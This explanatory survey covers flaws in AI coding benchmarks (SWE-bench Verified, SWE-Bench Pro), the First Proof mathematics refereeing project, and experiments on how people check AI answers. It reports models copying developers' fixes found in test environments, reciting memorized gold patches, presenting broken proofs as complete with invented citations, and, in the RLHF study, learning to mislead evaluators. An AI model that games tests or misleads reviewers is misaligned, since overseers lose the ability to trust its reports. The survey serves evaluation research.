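Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software in public. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed code change that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one test go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

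The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write a patch (a set of edits). It sees neither the tests nor the developer's own repair, known as the gold patch. To succeed, the model's patch must pass the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed until the gold patch was applied, and the "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed all along and check whether the model's patch has broken anything else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the model has solved the problem.

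The researchers checked that each fail-to-pass test fails on the broken code and passes once the gold patch is applied, but nobody checked the test against other repairs.

### The 2024 clean-up

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided that the function should keep ignoring the setting and warn users that it was obsolete. The task's test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see. A model therefore fails if it makes the setting work, even though that fixes the bug the user reported.

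OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the old one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of the same difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

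The developers had no rating scale for tests that are too weak, though they could mention such tests in a free-text field. The clean-up mostly guarded against tests rejecting correct solutions.

### The February 2026 audit

Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every flaw that any engineer reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which made those 82 extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable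 person or model.

In 49 of the 82, the tests enforced details of the gold patch that the task didn't require. One such task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to read "a : String" for a parameter declared as text. There are many ways to produce that output. The developer put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the project's test file begins by importing it. If a model's patch has no function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

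In another 26 tasks, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function nthroot_mod that looks for numbers x satisfying

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it misses a root when a is a multiple of p. With a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, the right-hand side leaves no remainder, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A model can repair this by handling the case separately. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues at once, and also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The benchmark's description has the text of only one issue, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often repaired the bug in the description correctly and then failed on the other two. The last 7 of the 82 tasks had assorted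 other flaws.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

The same 82 tasks allow a rough estimate of how often the reviewers in 2024 missed a flaw. The reviewers had removed about 1,160 tasks. If every removal was justified, three developers together let through about 7% of the flawed tasks. If all flaws were equally easy to spot and each developer independently missed a share r of them, then r³ = 0.07 and r is about 0.41. On those assumptions, a single experienced developer reading the issue, the tests and the gold patch would have missed about two flaws in five. OpenAI thought the filter had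 probably removed some good tasks, which would make the true miss rate higher.

### Models that had seen the repair

Some models solved tasks that should have been close to impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named edit_only that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Django's release notes are public and were evidently in the model's training data.

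OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch, so a model judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote out one gold patch from a snippet of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from another gold patch. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and gold patch when given only the task's identifier. These examples show that each model had seen some tasks, but not how many.

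This contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict. A capable model can solve a fair task without having seen it before, but it is unlikely to choose a name like get_annotation or edit_only unless it remembers it. On such tasks, the score mainly measures what was in the training data. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos 5, about 478 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of those tasks, so even if the model passed all 418 others, it must have passed about 60 flawed ones, by remembering the repair or by guessing well. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

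### Tests that accept wrong repairs

OpenAI's February audit could reveal little about weak tests, because it covered only tasks where o3 had struggled, and models pass weak tests easily. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, started from patches that had passed. They had GPT-5 write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First it wrote tests for code that the gold patch affects but the existing tests never run. Then it wrote deliberately wrong repairs that still passed, along with tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

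One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The function that does this accepts only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, so they would fail for anyone who had set a number as the password. The original test misses this because it uses only the password "secret". This looks like a real bug, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a sceptic could object that the new test also enforces a detail of the gold patch.

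GPT-5 had instructions to remove anything in the new tests that was specific to the gold patch, but when the researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found that 53 tasks still had tests with such details. They corrected these tests, and the figures above use the corrected versions. Even without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

It can also be hard for a person to tell whether a patch is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared 877 passing patches with the gold patches by running both on the same inputs. Wu and colleagues found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260 of them. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

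Maintainers apply a higher standard than any of these tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions for the study. The rejection rate isn't an error rate for the tests, because maintainers also care about style and upkeep, and the agents had no chance to revise their work.

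### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) designed the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with most of these problems in mind. They took 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731. To keep the tasks out of training data, they used projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse and bought private code from start-ups. To prevent false rejections, people wrote out the requirements for each task, including the names of any functions the tests call. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

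The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited these tasks, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

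The faults were similar to those in the older benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. This figure may overstate the agents' accuracy, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion and before assigning their labels. Engineers were more likely than the agents to find several faults in one task. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (69 tasks), and the agents did so in 4.1% (30 tasks).

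An agent can find an overly strict test by comparing it with the description. Finding a test that is too weak requires thinking of a wrong solution that would pass, and the engineers were apparently better at this.

The other 445 tasks got no such human review, so the 30% figure counts them all as sound. If one in ten had a fault that the filter missed, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Weak tests are the fault the filter is most likely to have missed, because it relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and weak tests produce few failures. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest this. On 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, their stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

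OpenAI had a competitive interest in the outcome. The 80.3% matches Claude Mythos 5's score in R&D World's table, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 58.6%. But OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February, and the outside evidence on weak tests doesn't depend on OpenAI's reviewers.

### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If models could not pass broken tasks, none could score more than about 70%. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed are broken. By the agents' count, at least 56 of them are broken.

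Weak tests account for some of these, since an incomplete repair can pass them. But the engineers found only 69 tasks where weak tests were the main fault. Even if a model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Using the agents' count, that minimum is 26.

Training data probably explains part of the remainder. OpenAI had found some memorised material from SWE-Bench Pro when it questioned models, though much less than from SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic reports that its checks flagged signs of memorisation on some SWE-bench problems. Anthropic added that Claude Opus 4.7's lead over its predecessor held when those problems were excluded.

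Models could also find the solution during the test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that an audit by the data company Datacurve found each project's full history, including the developer's repair, in SWE-Bench Pro's test environments. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center closed this route, but warns that more capable models may find others. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions this way, and replaced it with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE. The current version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, no longer includes DeepSWE either.

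Skill and luck presumably explain the rest. A broken task can still be solvable, and a strong model can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 105 tasks by cause.

### Writing new tasks or checking the old ones

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It concluded from the audit that experienced developers should write benchmarks specifically for testing models, and that agents can now check task quality at a scale that used to be impractical. The case for using agents rests on how much human review these benchmarks have already received.

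| Review by engineers | Tasks | Engineers per task | Individual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

At half an hour per review, this comes to about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. OpenAI eventually advised against using either benchmark. Model-written tests are far cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 per strengthened task, or about $1,250 for 251 tasks, plus their own time to find the 53 tasks whose tests were too strict.

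Agents are less reliable when they have to write the tests themselves. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, runs model-written tests on many different patches for each task. The best set of tests failed on the broken code and passed on the gold patch in 59% of tasks, but it also matched the official tests' results on every sampled patch in only 9% of tasks. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the official tests, but it is much easier to write a test that separates one wrong program from one right one than a test that can judge any program.

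When engineers write tasks from scratch, the same person can decide what to ask for and what to test, and there is no public repair for a model to memorise. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real projects, each with a secret solution and its own grading program. Nearly half of the tasks also have control patches that the grading program must classify correctly. Some are valid alternatives to the secret solution, and others are lazy or deliberately deceptive. The tests borrowed for SWE-bench never had to pass such a check. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private.

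The benchmark is small as a result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but 100 tasks with five runs each were too few to make this gap statistically significant. Pigott also selected tasks that were difficult for current models, and selecting this way tends to keep faulty tasks, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. The control patches reduce this risk for the tasks that have them.

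The two approaches work better together than either does alone. Engineers are needed most to decide what a task requires, since no amount of computing could settle whether the 51 patches were correct when the issue didn't specify the behavior in question. Agents can then check the tests against wrong solutions and alternative correct ones, which is tedious for people but costs little with models. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. The task description can then be short, because the tests no longer depend on particular function names. SWE-Bench Pro instead puts those names in the description, and one of its prompts is 6,008 characters long. With tailored tests, however, two models' solutions may be run against different tests, so a difference in score could come from the tests.

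ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids most disputes about requirements by asking a model to rebuild an existing program. The model can't read the original's code, but it can run the program to check anything the documentation leaves unclear. An agent wrote the tests by probing the original program, whose behaviour supplies the expected outputs. People still had to improve on the result. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a later set of 50 tasks with extra controls for duplicate tests, unfair tests and ways to cheat. The method also needs a finished program to copy, which a developer asking for a new feature doesn't have.

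## Thirty mathematicians grading AI proofs: First Proof

Unless a proof is formal, so that a computer can check every step, someone who knows the field has to read it and decide whether each step follows. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose can't be run like a program, and it can't be graded against an answer key, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and a correct one may look nothing like the recorded proof. FrontierMath avoids this problem by requiring only a final answer. Refereeing a proof is a form of labelling in which the annotator is a research mathematician and the label is a verdict on the whole argument.

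First Proof, a non-profit project led by mathematicians at Stanford, Berkeley, Texas and Harvard, tests AI systems this way. In February 2026 it began as an informal experiment, in which the organisers tested two chatbots on ten unpublished research questions, then posted the questions online and gave the public a week to solve them. *First Proof* (2026) reproduces the prompts. Nobody formally graded the answers, and Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature described this second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

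### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians contributed from their own research. Each problem came with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and another expert refereed each proof. Several leading models failed all ten problems in preliminary tests. The systems then had 24 hours for the whole set, without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check and combine its answers. The four systems produced 39 submissions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's interface kept one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering Problem 6.

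Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them reported on each submission without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions (a few easily corrected errors), ask for major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to repair) or reject it. The editors turned the reports into one verdict per submission. The first two grades count as passes.

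| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one system, but no single system passed more than six. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

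An answer key would have graded these proofs badly. Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, which means describing a set of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems gave three different interpretations, none matching the human solution. The referees passed all three, which a key based on the human solution would have rejected. Problem 8 asked whether a certain symmetry always extends to a larger structure, and the right answer is yes. Three systems set out to prove this. A script that checked only for "yes" would have accepted all three proofs, but none of them passed.

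### Where "minor revisions" ends

Twelve of the 17 passes were for proofs that needed minor revisions, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a minor revision. If only flawless proofs counted, no system would have solved more than two problems.

Some referees asked the editors where the boundary between minor and major revisions lay. The editors told them to imagine another mathematician in the field repairing the error. If the referee would be confident enough to accept the repair without reading it, the revision was minor. Otherwise it was major. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof could never be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

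Under the second rule, a submission that a journal would probably have rejected at once for plagiarism needed only minor revisions. Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. Three systems adapted his proof, and ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places without citing it.

Problem 3 was to find the values of p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The human solution proves the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result, but it proved the inequality for two other families of values and found counterexamples for nearly all p above 1/3. Three referees recommended minor revisions. They had to decide how much of an answer was enough, and no reference answer could have settled that question.

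One referee thought ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 10 was correct but estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up, which made the revisions major. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were on the edge of the "murky" threshold for a pass, so it gave the scores as ranges, with six or seven problems for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT. The editors' published verdicts give ProofCouncil six and ChatGPT five. In October, however, First Proof described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before, which implies an earlier score of seven. First Proof had presumably counted Problem 6, since the June report calls it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it.

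### Twelve hours of reading for each proof

Thirty referees working two eight-hour days make 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 submissions. Each submission received two or three reports, so a single report took between four and six hours. The true figure may be a little lower, since the referees can't have spent the whole meeting reading, but this estimate leaves out the editors' time.

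ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 hours on the nine problems for which First Proof logged its running time, an average of 39 minutes per proof, at a cost of about $12 each. The referees spent roughly 19 times as long on each proof as the model did. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness used nearly all of their 24 hours, but they worked on several problems at once and averaged a submission about every two and a half hours.

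The referees received modest research funding. If their time had cost $100 an hour, the bill would have been $48,000, about five times the four systems' computing costs. Even so, the review was fast, since journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI-generated solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Some of the correct proofs were so clumsy that they took hours to decipher, according to Moskowitz, and Abouzaid said the difficulty of checking was one of the main findings.

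Referees can't read proofs this way as fast as AI companies now produce them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came with a complete formal proof. Refereeing the remaining 216 or so at 12 hours each would take about 2,600 hours.

A test with few problems also measures success rates imprecisely. If a system solves seven out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Telling scores of 90% and 93% apart would require 660 problems per system. Refereeing the answers from two systems would take about 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one mathematician.

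### The third batch: a penalty for wrong proofs

More than half of the June submissions failed, and the referees had to read those too. A wrong proof scored no worse than a blank page, so the rules did not discourage submitting a doubtful one. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". In at least five of the 22 failed submissions, the system described its solution as only partial, but others presented a broken argument as a finished proof.

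First Proof introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could now score below zero for correctness, while blank pages and openly partial results scored exactly zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a submission passed if its referees' average was at least 0.5. Nine of the survey's authors helped build the UCLA harness.

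In a simplified version, a right proof earns 1 point and a wrong one −1. A system that believes its proof is right with probability q can then expect

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

points from submitting it, and none from leaving the page blank. It should submit only if q is above one half. Under the June rules, it should have submitted whenever q was above zero.

The penalty accounts for the time referees spend reading. If a right proof is worth V hours to a mathematician and any proof takes r hours to read, then reading a proof with probability q of being right is worthwhile only when qV > r, or q > r/V. A threshold of one half therefore treats a right proof as worth twice the time it takes to read. With a penalty of c points instead of 1, the threshold is c/(1 + c), so organisers who wanted systems to submit only at 90% confidence or higher would set the penalty at 9.

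The rest of the design was similar. Five systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and gave the anonymous submissions separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The table shows the base models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) and the number of problems each system passed.

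| System | Base models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, both well below what ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had cost in June. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. Comparing the two batches doesn't measure progress precisely, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

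Siege declined to submit proofs for five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted passed. At 10 or 12 hours per proof, this saved the referees more than 50 hours of reading. A count of passes gives no credit for that. On the simplified scale, Siege would have scored 3 − 2 = 1. MerLean, which passed on one more problem, would have scored 4 − 6 = −2 if it presented all its failed proofs as complete.

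The referees' verdicts can't be reused for a system that wasn't in the test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) introduces Ansatz, a system that its developers later ran on the third-batch problems. They had a language model compare the results with the published answers, and they say clearly that this was not a review of the proofs. Such a comparison would have accepted all three "yes" answers to Problem 8 that failed in June.

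### Hard steps missing, easy steps in full

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the June referees repeatedly saw the systems work through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but rush the hardest step. There, the systems often appealed to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. In at least 12 of the 39 submissions, referees flagged a citation that was wrong, irrelevant or invented.

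In one extreme case, ChatGPT answered Problem 4 by quoting a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, then deducing the result in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 8, ChatGPT explained easy material clearly and at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant works. On Problem 3, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that they attributed to the literature. The referees couldn't find either lemma in the cited sources and constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA versions.

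Other errors were harder to see. Problem 5 asked whether a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held at every starting point, but it holds only at "almost every" point, a technical term that allows exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors said a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint this error.

A reader who spot-checks such a proof is likely to miss the gap. Suppose one of a proof's 20 steps is wrong and a reader checks five at random. The chance of finding the error is 25%. With three readers checking independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 58%. But if all three check the five steps that are easiest to follow, and the error is in the hardest one, they will all miss it and agree that the proof is sound. Careful detail in the easy steps can also mislead them, because in a human author's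 work it is often a sign that the rest is careful too.

The better strategy is to find the hardest part of the proof and read it first, which takes an expert. The First Proof referees also had some help, since several of their reports compare a submission with the human solution, but a referee reading the first proof of a new theorem has no other solution to compare it with.

Citations had improved by October, but First Proof still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. For a reader who has to decide if a proof is right, it matters more whether systems still skip the hardest step, though better citations would make those gaps easier to find.

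### How far the referees agreed

The June reports have since become a test for automatic graders. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Abouzaid, started from the 39 submissions. They dropped one system, evidently Momus, whose proofs each had many errors. From the other 29 submissions, they kept only those that every referee had rated flawless or every referee had failed. This left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed.

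The referees agreed on more than 16 of the 29 proofs, and they seem to have agreed almost completely on which ones should pass. The selection removed every proof that needed minor revisions, including at least six on which all the referees had recommended exactly that. The 13 flawed proofs match the number that the editors failed from these three systems and are almost certainly the same ones, in which case no referee passed any of them. The summaries of the 16 proofs that the editors passed mention no referee who wanted to fail one. Referees did disagree about how good or bad some proofs were. One called ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 flawless while another wanted minor revisions, and those reading its answer to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

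The strong agreement is encouraging, but the referees weren't fully independent. They sat in the same building for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. They also came from lists suggested by the problems' authors, and Schwartz was apparently one of the referees for Problem 2. First Proof's rule about minor revisions also removed a source of disagreement, since referees couldn't fail a correct proof for being unreadable.

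Automatic graders did much worse on the 16 proofs. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to merge the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, and measured how many a grader could find. In their method, the model first rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. This should help with skipped steps, because a gap is harder to overlook in a small module. In one run with this method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched an error on the list. When it read each proof whole, it found 54%, and 76% of its objections matched. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with the modular method, but barely raised it with whole-proof reading.

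There were only 24 errors, so the gap between 66% and 54% is about three errors, and the 95% interval around the 66% is roughly 47% to 85%. GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest model, so a current one would probably find more errors. But these were the clearest cases, because the selection had removed every proof on which a referee wanted minor revisions. The set also had only three correct proofs, too few to estimate how often an automatic grader would reject good work.

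## What people miss when they check AI answers: three experiments

The referees at First Proof knew the field and had several hours for each proof. Most people who check AI answers have a few minutes, so they judge by signs such as whether the text is fluent, detailed and confident. These signs work fairly well for human writing, because a person who gives an exact figure has usually looked it up, and one who doesn't understand a subject usually writes about it vaguely. But a language model produces an invented figure as easily as a real one, and its wrong answers often read as well as its right ones.

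Suppose 70% of the answers a reader sees are right, and 90% of those are polished. If only 30% of the wrong answers are polished, as might be true of human authors, a polished answer has an 88% chance of being right (0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09)). If 85% of the wrong answers are polished, the chance falls to 71% (0.63 / (0.63 + 0.255)). That is barely above the 70% for all answers, so polish is almost no evidence that an answer is right, but a reader used to human authors will still treat it as strong evidence. Long answers are also harder to check, because a reader has to remember page 2 to notice that page 30 contradicts it.

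Three experiments have measured how well people do at this, using outputs that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

### Training a model on people's approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them look better.

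In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole passage takes about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The reference answer for each reading question came from three to five readers with no time limit, and the one for each program came from an average of 34 tests.

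Evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the training signal | False acceptances, before | False acceptances, after | All errors, before | All errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
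| Reading, ratings from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Across the three setups, RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first setup, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, more often than if they had guessed at random.

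The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them got worse, depending on the setup, which is too many for the decline to be due to a few gullible people.

RLHF had changed the wrong answers themselves. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the model had originally defended the wrong answer with loose reasoning about subscriptions. After RLHF, it supported the answer with invented quotations full of dollar figures, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the one written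 after passed only 26.8%. But the later program passed every test the evaluators thought of, whereas programs from before RLHF often failed the first test.

A little algebra shows why training on approval can have this effect. If a share a of the outputs is right, and evaluators approve a share t of the right outputs and a share f of the wrong ones, then

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Training can raise approval by making more outputs right or by making wrong outputs more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 70% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to approval, because the approval rate is 30 points higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Raising the approval rate for wrong outputs by one point adds 0.5, because half the outputs are wrong. With careful evaluators who approve 95%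 of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, a point of accuracy would add 0.9. Poor checking therefore rewards persuasion more than accuracy, even if no developer intends it. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which made them more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The experiment used small models of about seven billion parameters, so its percentages don't carry over to current systems. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to do that. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. False acceptances also rose by more than 23 points in the Chatbot Arena setup, which is closer to commercial practice.

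By the same formula, the incentive to persuade weakens as models improve. When a model is right 95% of the time, raising the false acceptance rate by one percentage point raises approval by only 0.05 points. The incentive stays strong on hard tasks, where models still fail often and people are worst at checking answers.

### Bugs that paid reviewers overlook

In an OpenAI experiment described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), reviewers could take as long as they needed to review a program, and the median review took about 50 minutes. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals.

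The researchers needed to know where the errors were, so they first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to create a list of n empty lists. A contractor changed a line to `[[]] * n`, which looks right and prints the expected result. But Python makes only one empty list and refers to it n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

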